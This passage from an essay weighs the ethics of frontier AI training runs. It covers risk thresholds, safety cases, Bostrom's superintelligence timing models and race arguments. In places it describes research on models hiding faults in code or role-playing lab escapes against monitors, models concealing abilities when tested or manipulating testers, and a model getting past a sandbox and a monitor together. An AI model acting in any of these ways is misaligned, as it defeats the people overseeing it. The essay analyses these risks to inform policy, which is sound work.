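| Nuclear plants, UK | Death of a member of the public | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million | Koessler and colleagues |

The two aircraft limits differ by a factor of 10,000 because they measure different things. A promise to make AI "as safe as flying" therefore means little until somebody specifies the harm and the period it covers.

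Under the British nuclear standard, a yearly risk to a member of the public becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000. Aaronson's 2 percent is 200 times that level, and the illustrative one in 950 is about ten times it. One run a year with a one-in-a-million risk would be on the edge of what the standard calls broadly acceptable. But this standard is based on the risk to one person, regardless of how many others would die with her. Kent's illustrative limit of 1 in 10^15 a year, which takes all the deaths into account, is a billion times stricter than one in a million. Whether a limit is based on each person's risk or on the total number of deaths therefore matters far more here than which regulator's limits we use.

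These limits also allow for occasional failures. A country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the American limit, should expect one damaged core every century. It can recover from that and improve the other 99 reactors. Nobody could recover from extinction, so the limit for it would have to be stricter, though we can't work out from this how much stricter.

### Limits proposed for AI

In 2024, AI companies did not appear to have any such limits. Koessler and colleagues found that companies instead used capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. The researchers proposed adding risk thresholds, which set explicit maximum levels of probability and harm. For example, a company might promise that its model would not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

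A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its new model carries is acceptable. The main weakness of such a limit is that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a company that has to get below a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators had the best claim to choose the acceptable level of risk.

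Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still relied on capability thresholds. Crossing one shows that a model could contribute to some harm, but not how likely that harm is. Companies also often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice requires to account for models that improve after the assessment, tests that miss abilities, and safeguards that fail.

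Lawmakers have avoided probabilities too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues consider such a number useful only as a first filter, because it measures computation rather than danger. In the United States, Anthropic has promoted a draft federal bill. According to an opinion column in Zeteo, regulators would use it to block models that posed a threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. A trigger for one kind of intervention doesn't make smaller harms acceptable, so the column is unfair to treat this one as permission to kill 50 people. The bigger problem is that the threshold, as the column describes it, includes no probability. Almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to 50 deaths, so someone would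 still have to decide how high the probability must be to justify blocking a model.

Engels and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, call the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", after the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set for the Trinity test. They also tried to measure whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. They had one model play against another that was guarding against it, in games such as hiding a fault in a computer program or role-playing an escape from a laboratory. They then calculated how well supervision would work through a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. For a top model 400 points above the first supervisor on a chess-style rating of general ability, the calculated success rate was about 52 percent in debates and 9 percent in the escape game.

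Role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping, so these figures don't estimate the real danger. But they do show that this kind of supervision is far from supporting a claim that the risk is one in a million.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a developer nevertheless published a careful report putting the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers shouldn't adopt that figure as their own, because it is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

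P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. That possibility adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

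One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of how often such arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on it. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument can also fail even when its calculations are right, because the model leaves out something important or the theory behind it is false.

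When a report estimates the risk at one in a billion, doubt about its argument pushes the estimate up, because the true risk could be much higher but can hardly be any lower. For most estimates, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

A safety argument can be useful even if it might be wrong. Adding a second argument that doesn't share the first's weaknesses can help greatly. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example drops to about two in a billion. CERN's reviewers strengthened their case this way by supporting their theory with evidence from the survival of stars.

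*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) takes the same idea further. It suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the collider's safety assessment contained an error, and this chance makes up most of its upper bound on the risk of disaster. The bound is correct but very high, because an error in the assessment would not cause a black hole, and physicists had little reason to expect one even without the assessment.

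For a superintelligence, the risk that remains if the safety argument fails could be much larger. Hubinger's 10 percent can serve as a stand-in for that risk, although he meant it for a whole decade of AI development. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the total risk is one in 10,000, and if it has a one-in-ten chance, the total is one in 100. OpenAI's safety case for its September run was wrong about something as basic as whether the model could reach the internet, so one in ten may not be too pessimistic. To get the total below one in a million, the developer would need an argument with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of being flawed. That is at least 100 times more reliable than the medical papers in the retraction study, and her figure of one in a billion would hardly affect the total.

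### What testing can establish

Häggström thinks developers must convincingly demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have "utterly failed" to do so. The obvious way to demonstrate it is by testing. If a fault never appears in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that it occurs less often than about 3 in *n*. To show that a fault occurs in fewer than one in a million uses, a developer needs about 3 million trials without seeing it. That is feasible for a chatbot's wrong answers, but testers cannot run trials of extinction, so they have to look for warning signs and hope they have chosen the right ones.

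The record of past models is even less informative. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month of Häggström's essay, and humanity survived. Even if the release had carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 90 percent chance of surviving it. If 35 equally dangerous releases all passed without disaster, we could be 95 percent confident only that each carried a risk below about 8 percent.

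Häggström adds three practical objections to the tests that companies now use. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will face, and users of GPT-4 kept finding new abilities for months after its release. A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do. If a dangerous model passes a test as reliably as a safe one, the developer learns nothing from a pass, however many times she repeats the test. Finally, somebody has to use the model to test it. Staff who check whether a model is dangerously good at manipulation are the first people it could manipulate. Häggström was writing about release, but this last objection also applies before release, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

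### How a safety case would try

A safety case is meant to support a stronger claim than testing alone can, by combining test results with an argument about how the system works and what would stop it if it misbehaved. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, a sandbox, a monitor and an automatic stop, and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. Fouchier multiplied probabilities in the same way for his influenza laboratory, and the calculation has the same weakness here. The failures may not be independent, because a model capable enough to get out of the sandbox may also be able to avoid setting off the monitor.

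How much a safety case can prove depends on how familiar the system is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four situations. Engineers can check a simple existing machine directly. They can check only part of a complicated one and have to extrapolate to the rest. For a new design of a known kind, such as the next model of an aircraft, they rely on its predecessors, tests of its components and well-established theory, and licensing authorities routinely approve such designs. A superintelligence would be unprecedented in kind, which leaves only analogies and contested theories. Reviewers could judge the quality of the reasoning, but they couldn't check the argument or its conclusion against experience.

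This also limits the case against a run. Barrett and colleagues examined Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods can produce a superintelligence, that it would not share human aims, that it would overpower its makers, and that nobody would get a second try. They suspect that the argument's defenders couldn't refute every serious objection. If neither side can prove its case, the decision depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

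Barrett and colleagues suggest making decisions more familiar by taking gradual steps and using strong, independent layers of protection. A model slightly more capable than the last is like the next model of an aircraft, in that its predecessor provides some evidence about it. This is good advice, but gradual steps mean more releases, and their risks accumulate. The steps reduce the total danger only if each one teaches developers enough to make the next safer, and if developers stop when it doesn't. They also offer little reassurance if a dangerous ability appears suddenly between steps.

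### Is proof of safety too much to ask?

Someone who wants to go ahead can reply that proof of safety is impossible. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. None of them could have shown in advance that their inventions would do no terrible harm, and if society had required them to, we would still be copying books by hand.

A critic of frontier training can ask for good evidence that the risk is below some stated level, as aviation regulators do, rather than for certainty. No one can currently provide that evidence for a run that might produce a superintelligence, so the defender is right that the demand amounts to a ban for now. But that doesn't make it unreasonable. If a company can't find any way to test a new drug, it still isn't allowed to sell it. The same demand wouldn't have applied to the printing press, because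 no one had a serious reason to think it might kill everyone.

The reply is stronger against critics who keep raising the standard. Aaronson complains that opponents of nuclear power worked on the principle that any plant cheap enough to compete couldn't be safe enough. To be fair to developers, whoever sets the burden should say beforehand what level of risk is low enough and what evidence would show it, so that the threshold restrains critics as well as companies.

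There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer rather than the people at risk. She creates the danger, chooses when to start and has access to the model, while a farmer on another continent can't inspect it. But she gains from a low estimate of the risk, so someone with no stake in the run should decide whether her safety case is good enough.

That person would have to decide without precise numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned against the launch, and they had no large statistical trials to draw on either. NASA could have postponed the launch, and a delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives. When people must choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, they have to work with rough expert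 judgement.

Häggström concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. If the risk is tens of percent, it hardly matters who has the burden of proof, since very few people would accept such odds for a product. If the risk is unknown, his conclusion depends on requiring the developer to show that it is small. That requirement seems right for a run whose main purpose is a better product, because little is lost by delaying a run that would have been safe. It is harder to defend if millions of people would die because of the delay.

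## Do the benefits to people now alive justify the risk?

About 62 million people die every year, mostly from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence could cure both, each year of delay would mean a great many deaths that it could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case for going ahead on these grounds, and he doesn't claim that the danger is small.

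### Surgery instead of roulette

Critics often compare building a superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom disagrees because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares us to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, her risk of dying on any given day is small, but she can expect to live only several more months. Bypass surgery might kill her or give her many more years in better health. She could sensibly accept a high risk, or wait a little if a more skilful surgeon would soon be available.

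That is true of each person now alive, but not of humanity, which has outlived every earlier generation. The comparison therefore relies on a person-affecting view, in which the only effects that matter morally are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom uses a simple version that counts only the interests of people alive today, and he leaves future generations for later work.

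### How much risk is a longer life worth?

Bostrom's first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Someone who faced that risk every year would live 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

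(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The general version also counts how good the years are. Let m0 be a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence and m1 the risk after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case. At a constant risk m, life expectancy is 1/m. Never launching is then worth q0/m0 and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1, so launching is better when

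x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The limit depends much more on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If life expectancy rose from 40 to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If it rose from 40 to 41, the limit would be 2.4 percent. A developer can't cite the 97 percent figure to defend an ordinary frontier run, because it applies only to a system that would nearly abolish death from old age.

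The model also assumes that everybody gets the treatment and that failure means a quick death. If a misaligned system kept people alive under conditions they thought worse than death, the limit would be lower.

### How long should the patient wait?

A developer could also launch later, when the system is safer. In Bostrom's timing models, research reduces the chance of disaster by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. For a person with a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, the gain and the risk of dying nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only about 8 months. If the risk of disaster starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting raises the chance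 of success from 50 to 55 percent. That proportional gain of 10 percent clearly outweighs the person's risk of dying that year, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

In symbols, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where r is the continuous rate of safety progress, about 0.105 for a reduction of 10 percent a year. That gives a risk of about 19 percent. If research cut the risk by half each year, it would be worth waiting until it reached 3.4 percent. If research cut it by only 1 percent a year, people should launch at anything below 69 percent, because waiting would achieve so little. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

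Bostrom then adds three refinements. He gives less weight to years further in the future (discounting), makes life after the launch twice as good, and makes each extra year worth less to someone who already has many. As he points out, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. The table adds these refinements one at a time, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year. The waits come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the limits in the last column follow from its formulas.

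| What the model counts | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 97% |
| The same, discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 44% |
| Also twice the quality after launch | None | 6.7 years | 72% |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 61% |

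Discounting alone more than halves the limit, because at 3 percent a year the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 and the 40 years are worth 18. Bostrom bases the diminishing value of additional years on studies in health economics. Nobody in those studies had centuries to live, so applying the result to a life of 1,400 years is largely guesswork.

The models also overestimate how many people would die during a short delay. They assume a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40, which would mean about 550,000 deaths a day in a population of 8 billion, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom reports. This assumption gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. The actual death rate is about 0.8 percent a year. With that rate in the first timing model, the best wait at a 20 percent risk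 is about 11 years, or perhaps 9 years if we allow for today's population growing older, instead of 8 months. This correction greatly weakens the case for hurrying, though it leaves the 97 percent limit unchanged.

### Who gains most from an early launch?

The best time to launch differs from person to person. Suppose that the risk from a launch is 50 percent now and falls by 10 percent a year. On the first timing model, an 85-year-old with an average of 5 years left should want to launch now, and would accept any risk up to 65 percent. A child with an average of 70 years left should want to wait 14 years, until the risk is about 11 percent.

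Bostrom says that old, sick, poor or miserable people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and he thinks doing so here would favour launching earlier.

Bostrom considers the objection that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life, so further years would add little. If that were right, the young would have the stronger claim and the best launch date would be much later. He replies that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

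The argument from priority is weaker for the poor than for the old. A poor person gains from an early launch only if the benefits reach her, and Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would share them. Poor countries also have younger populations, although he argues that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

### Fast to capability, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. Later, progress would slow as they ran out of easy problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years after that, and then 2 percent. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if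 it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. If the initial risk is 50 percent, developers following this policy would launch after 1.3 years, with a risk of about 26 percent.

If a pause is most useful once the system exists, it can make sense to build it sooner and then pause before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally be five years away, and research would cut a 20 percent risk by a tenth each year until then. If developers could speed up as much as they liked, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

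Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In another model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and it fails a test with a probability equal to the current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, testing shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raised the risk, but people were better off overall because they waited less for safe systems. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

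This advice has a serious gap when applied to a training run, because Bostrom's models assume that all the danger comes at launch and none from building the system or studying it before release. Yet the incidents of July and September 2026 both happened before release. If training or testing a superintelligence could itself cause a catastrophe, a pause afterwards would come too late to prevent it. The models would then apply to the decision to start the run, before anyone could benefit from the rapid safety research that Bostrom expects.

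Progress in ordinary medicine would also weaken the case for speed. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry less risk of death than a 10-year wait does now. He thinks more limited AI could produce such a breakthrough, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

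Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody has full control over the timing, and a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early, push the work into secret or military programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. Computers and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, making progress more abrupt when it ended. These warnings are reasonable, but they apply more to some kinds of pause than to others, since a company can delay its own training run without international enforcement.

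### A patient decides for herself

The patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences assumed in the models. He guesses, without survey evidence, that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom can answer that people may refuse because they don't believe in the benefit or haven't understood their own interests. But a developer who overrode their refusal on those grounds would be acting for their own good against their will, and Häggström rejects this kind of paternalism when it carries a high chance of killing everyone.

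In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter similarly complained that the analysis leaves the decision about surgery to a planner who ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but somebody can still work out the trade-offs to help her choose. He meant to do the same for AI, whoever ought to make that decision. This is a good defence of the calculation, but it does not justify a company in using the calculation to decide on everyone's behalf.

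The commenter also expected people to use the paper to justify speeding up, regardless of its qualifications. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. Häggström goes further and accuses him of writing the paper so that he can advance a bold conclusion and then retreat to a modest one when challenged. The charge is partly fair, since Bostrom includes clear disclaimers but also states flatly that surgery is "the appropriate analogy". However, his choice of emphasis doesn't affect whether his calculations are correct.

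### Killing most people to help a few

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Another commenter applied this reading to a case in which somebody could kill 97 percent of humanity for certain and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 more years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years (0.03 × 1,400), so the first model treats this as an improvement. Almost everyone would consider it monstrous to kill 7.76 billion people so that 240 million could live much longer.

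Bostrom replied that the first model was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and it leaves out other things that matter, such as how benefits are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also leave survivors and victims very unequal, while everyone would share the same fate in the gamble on technology.

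The commenter replied that the timing models have the same problem. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the first timing model is after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Judged by life expectancy alone, taking that risk is equivalent to killing about 2.5 billion people for certain. The commenter thought the risk was worse, because extinction would leave no survivors to have children and rebuild.

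Bostrom is right that the two cases aren't morally identical, but the example shows that a rise in average life expectancy alone can't justify an act. His distinction between killing people and letting technology progress is also more useful to a government than to a developer. A government that declines to ban a training run is arguably letting progress continue, but the developer who starts the run is doing something that may kill people.

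### Children and the survival of the world

People also care about their children, and many want humanity to continue after they die. The commenter who had raised the patient's wishes made this point too, and Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. In the paper, he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. He left the wish for humanity to continue to a separate analysis that would focus on preventing extinction.

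That answer is unsatisfying because the wish belongs to people alive now, like a mother's wish for her children to outlive her. Someone who counts only the interests of existing people can still count it, and extinction would make it impossible to fulfil. The disagreement is partly about how strong such wishes are. Bostrom said that voters and governments care far more about current citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. One of his critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years and that most politicians would be horrified by the end of humanity. Both are probably right, since people can put their own generation first and still refuse to risk human extinction.

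Even modest concern for later generations can change the result substantially. In the first timing model, the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, until the risk was about 6 percent instead of 19.

The same critic objected that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If people in 1500 had had a drug with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of ending ageing, then by the first model they should have released it. We can be glad they had no such drug, since releasing it would have carried an even chance that none of us would be born. A successful drug would have saved everybody then alive, and Bostrom could say that we are glad only because we know we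 were born. But most of us would also think it wrong of that generation to stake all of later history on its own survival.

### If future people count

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes three views about whether and why human extinction would be bad. Equivalence views hold that it is bad only because of how it happens, for example because billions of people die in terror. On these views, nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity died out peacefully. Further-loss views hold that extinction is also bad because of what would be lost, such as future happiness, knowledge and art. Pro-extinction views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed, perhaps because so much human life involves suffering.

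Bostrom's model fits equivalence views best, because it counts only what happens to people now alive. People who hold a pro-extinction view can still object to a dangerous run, since they may think that humanity should end only by choice and not by killing. Further-loss views change the calculation most. With the earlier figure of 100 trillion possible future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected trillion lives. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, less than a thousandth of that number. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that if all possible people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

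Someone who takes this view may still want superintelligence eventually, because something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that background risk against the risk of launching. According to Bostrom, the best time to launch in this model is when the proportional rate at which safety is improving equals the yearly background risk of extinction. His own first timing model has the same trade-off, but uses one person's risk of dying instead of humanity's risk of extinction.

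Caring about future people makes the wait much longer. Suppose humanity has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of dying out from some other cause, and a superintelligence would remove this danger. If safety progress cuts the risk from a launch by 10 percent a year, it is worth waiting until that risk has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.9 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, that takes 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's model. At today's rate, 1.8 billion people would die in the meantime, a very heavy loss that someone who cares about future people has to accept.

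If the background danger were one in 200 a year, the acceptable risk from a launch would rise to about 4.5 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more. These figures depend entirely on estimates of the background danger, which are as uncertain as estimates of the danger from AI.

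### Growth against extinction risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth. He considers an AI technology that makes the economy grow faster but has the same chance of causing extinction every year it is in use. A planner who wants to do the most good has to decide how long to use it. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

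Suppose the AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life today is worth six times what a person spends in a year. If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, the planner should use the AI for 40 years and then switch it off. Incomes would be about 55 times as high, but there would be a 33 percent chance that everyone had died by then. If each doubling is instead worth half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. In that case, people who are already rich gain little from more income, such as a second car, but still have their whole lives to lose, so wealth alone becomes a poor reason to risk extinction.

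Longer life is a much better reason to accept the risk than economic growth. Jones also found that if the AI reduces deaths from other causes, the planner should accept a far higher total risk. She is then trading lives for lives, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra cars do. This supports Bostrom's choice to build his case on medicine instead of prosperity. A developer who promises mainly economic growth therefore has a weak argument for taking a serious risk.

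All these models treat AI as a danger that people can avoid by waiting. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that standing still may also be dangerous. If a risky technology such as nuclear weapons already exists, faster progress can reduce the total danger by bringing protective technology sooner and by making societies rich enough to want to spend more on safety. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high, and that below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

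This is a good argument against stopping technological progress in general, but it doesn't show that every new technology makes us safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is about the overall pace of technology. A government could encourage faster work on vaccines, clean energy and computer security while forbidding a training run that might kill everyone. To use their argument, a developer would have to show that her run would reduce other dangers by more than the danger it added.

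## Does it matter that someone else would train the model anyway?

The other danger developers most often cite is a rival's training run. They argue that if someone less careful is going to build a superintelligence anyway, a careful developer makes everyone safer by joining the race.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was founded partly because he hoped a company that built AI carefully could bring the total risk below what it would be without that company. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top", in which Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its practices attract staff whom rivals also want. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

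The argument that someone else would train the model anyway depends on four claims: rivals will build the system regardless, the developer is safer than they are, her participation doesn't speed up the race much, and it is permissible to endanger everyone as long as the total danger falls.

### Would rivals go ahead?

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed within days, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Agreeing required nothing of them, but now it is harder for any of them to say that the others would never slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, points out that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. For each of them, "someone else" is largely the other company. Sharma and Monalisa, writing about Coxon's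 resignation from Anthropic, observe that each company can believe it is acting responsibly while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

Developers also cite competition from China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to get there first could provoke it to do so. But intentions can change, and neither government has shown much interest in stopping. As Alberto reports, President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development.

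If one company stopped tomorrow, the others would quite plausibly carry on, but it is much less clear what they would do if the leading companies and both governments tried to stop together. In an online debate about Mikhail Samin's criticism of Anthropic, one participant compared developers who call the technology inevitable to a general who says that war is inevitable and the only question is how to fight it well, and who would never accept responsibility for starting one.

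### How much acceleration is too much?

Suppose four companies are racing to build the first superintelligence. Each is equally likely to win, and whichever wins has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. A careful developer then joins, with the same chance of winning as the others but only a 10 percent chance of disaster if she wins. The total risk falls to

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

For a population of 8 billion, that is 160 million fewer expected deaths.

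Now suppose that the extra competition makes the race end sooner, and that each year of safety research would have cut everyone's risk by a tenth. If the race ends a year early, the total risk is 18% / 0.9 = 20 percent, so her joining has not reduced it. If the race ends more than a year early, her joining has increased the risk. The table shows how the break-even point moves under different assumptions.

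| Assumptions | Total risk if joining doesn't speed up the race | Acceleration that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 18% | 12 months |
| The careful developer's risk is 15%, not 10% | 19% | 6 months |
| Safety research cuts risk by a fifth each year, not a tenth | 18% | 6 months |
| Both of these changes | 19% | 3 months |
| As above, but rivals copy her methods and their risk falls to 18% | 16.4% | 23 months |

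The bottom row represents the race to the top, and it shows why Amodei's argument relies so heavily on rivals copying Anthropic. But he admits that although a leading company has more influence on the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes the race to the top works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

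Nobody knows how many months Anthropic has added to the AI race or removed from it, but a company that has shortened the race can't easily lengthen it again. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that keeping this policy would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. A company that had shortened the race by six months would need far stronger measures to make up for it.

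The claim to be safer is also hard to check, because the developer making it is judging itself. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public in November 2026. It may still be the most careful of the leading companies, but in the example above, if it is 25% less dangerous than the others rather than 50%, the acceleration it can justify falls from a year to six months.

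### Does it excuse the one who does it?

Even if joining lowers the total risk from 20 to 18 percent, the careful developer now has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone herself (0.2 × 10%). She can answer that the risk from her rivals has fallen from 20 to 16 percent. Someone who judges acts only by their expected results will accept that answer, but many others won't.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams objected that a theory that just tells George to take the job leaves out his integrity. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, beyond our responsibility for what others do. This explains why George may refuse,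 but it is less convincing as a reason why he must, because the victims of the other chemist's weapons might wish he had taken the job.

"It would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse when the act is plainly wrong. A hired killer is still a murderer even if his employer has a second killer waiting. So many aircraft bombed Dresden that hardly any single crew made a difference to the destruction, but Christopher Kutz, in his 2000 book *Complicity*, holds the crews accountable because they intentionally took part in what they did together. By the same reasoning, an AI company shares responsibility for a dangerous race even if the race would have ended the same way without it. But someone can take part in a wrong to reduce the harm, like a prison guard who keeps his job so he can smuggle food to the prisoners.

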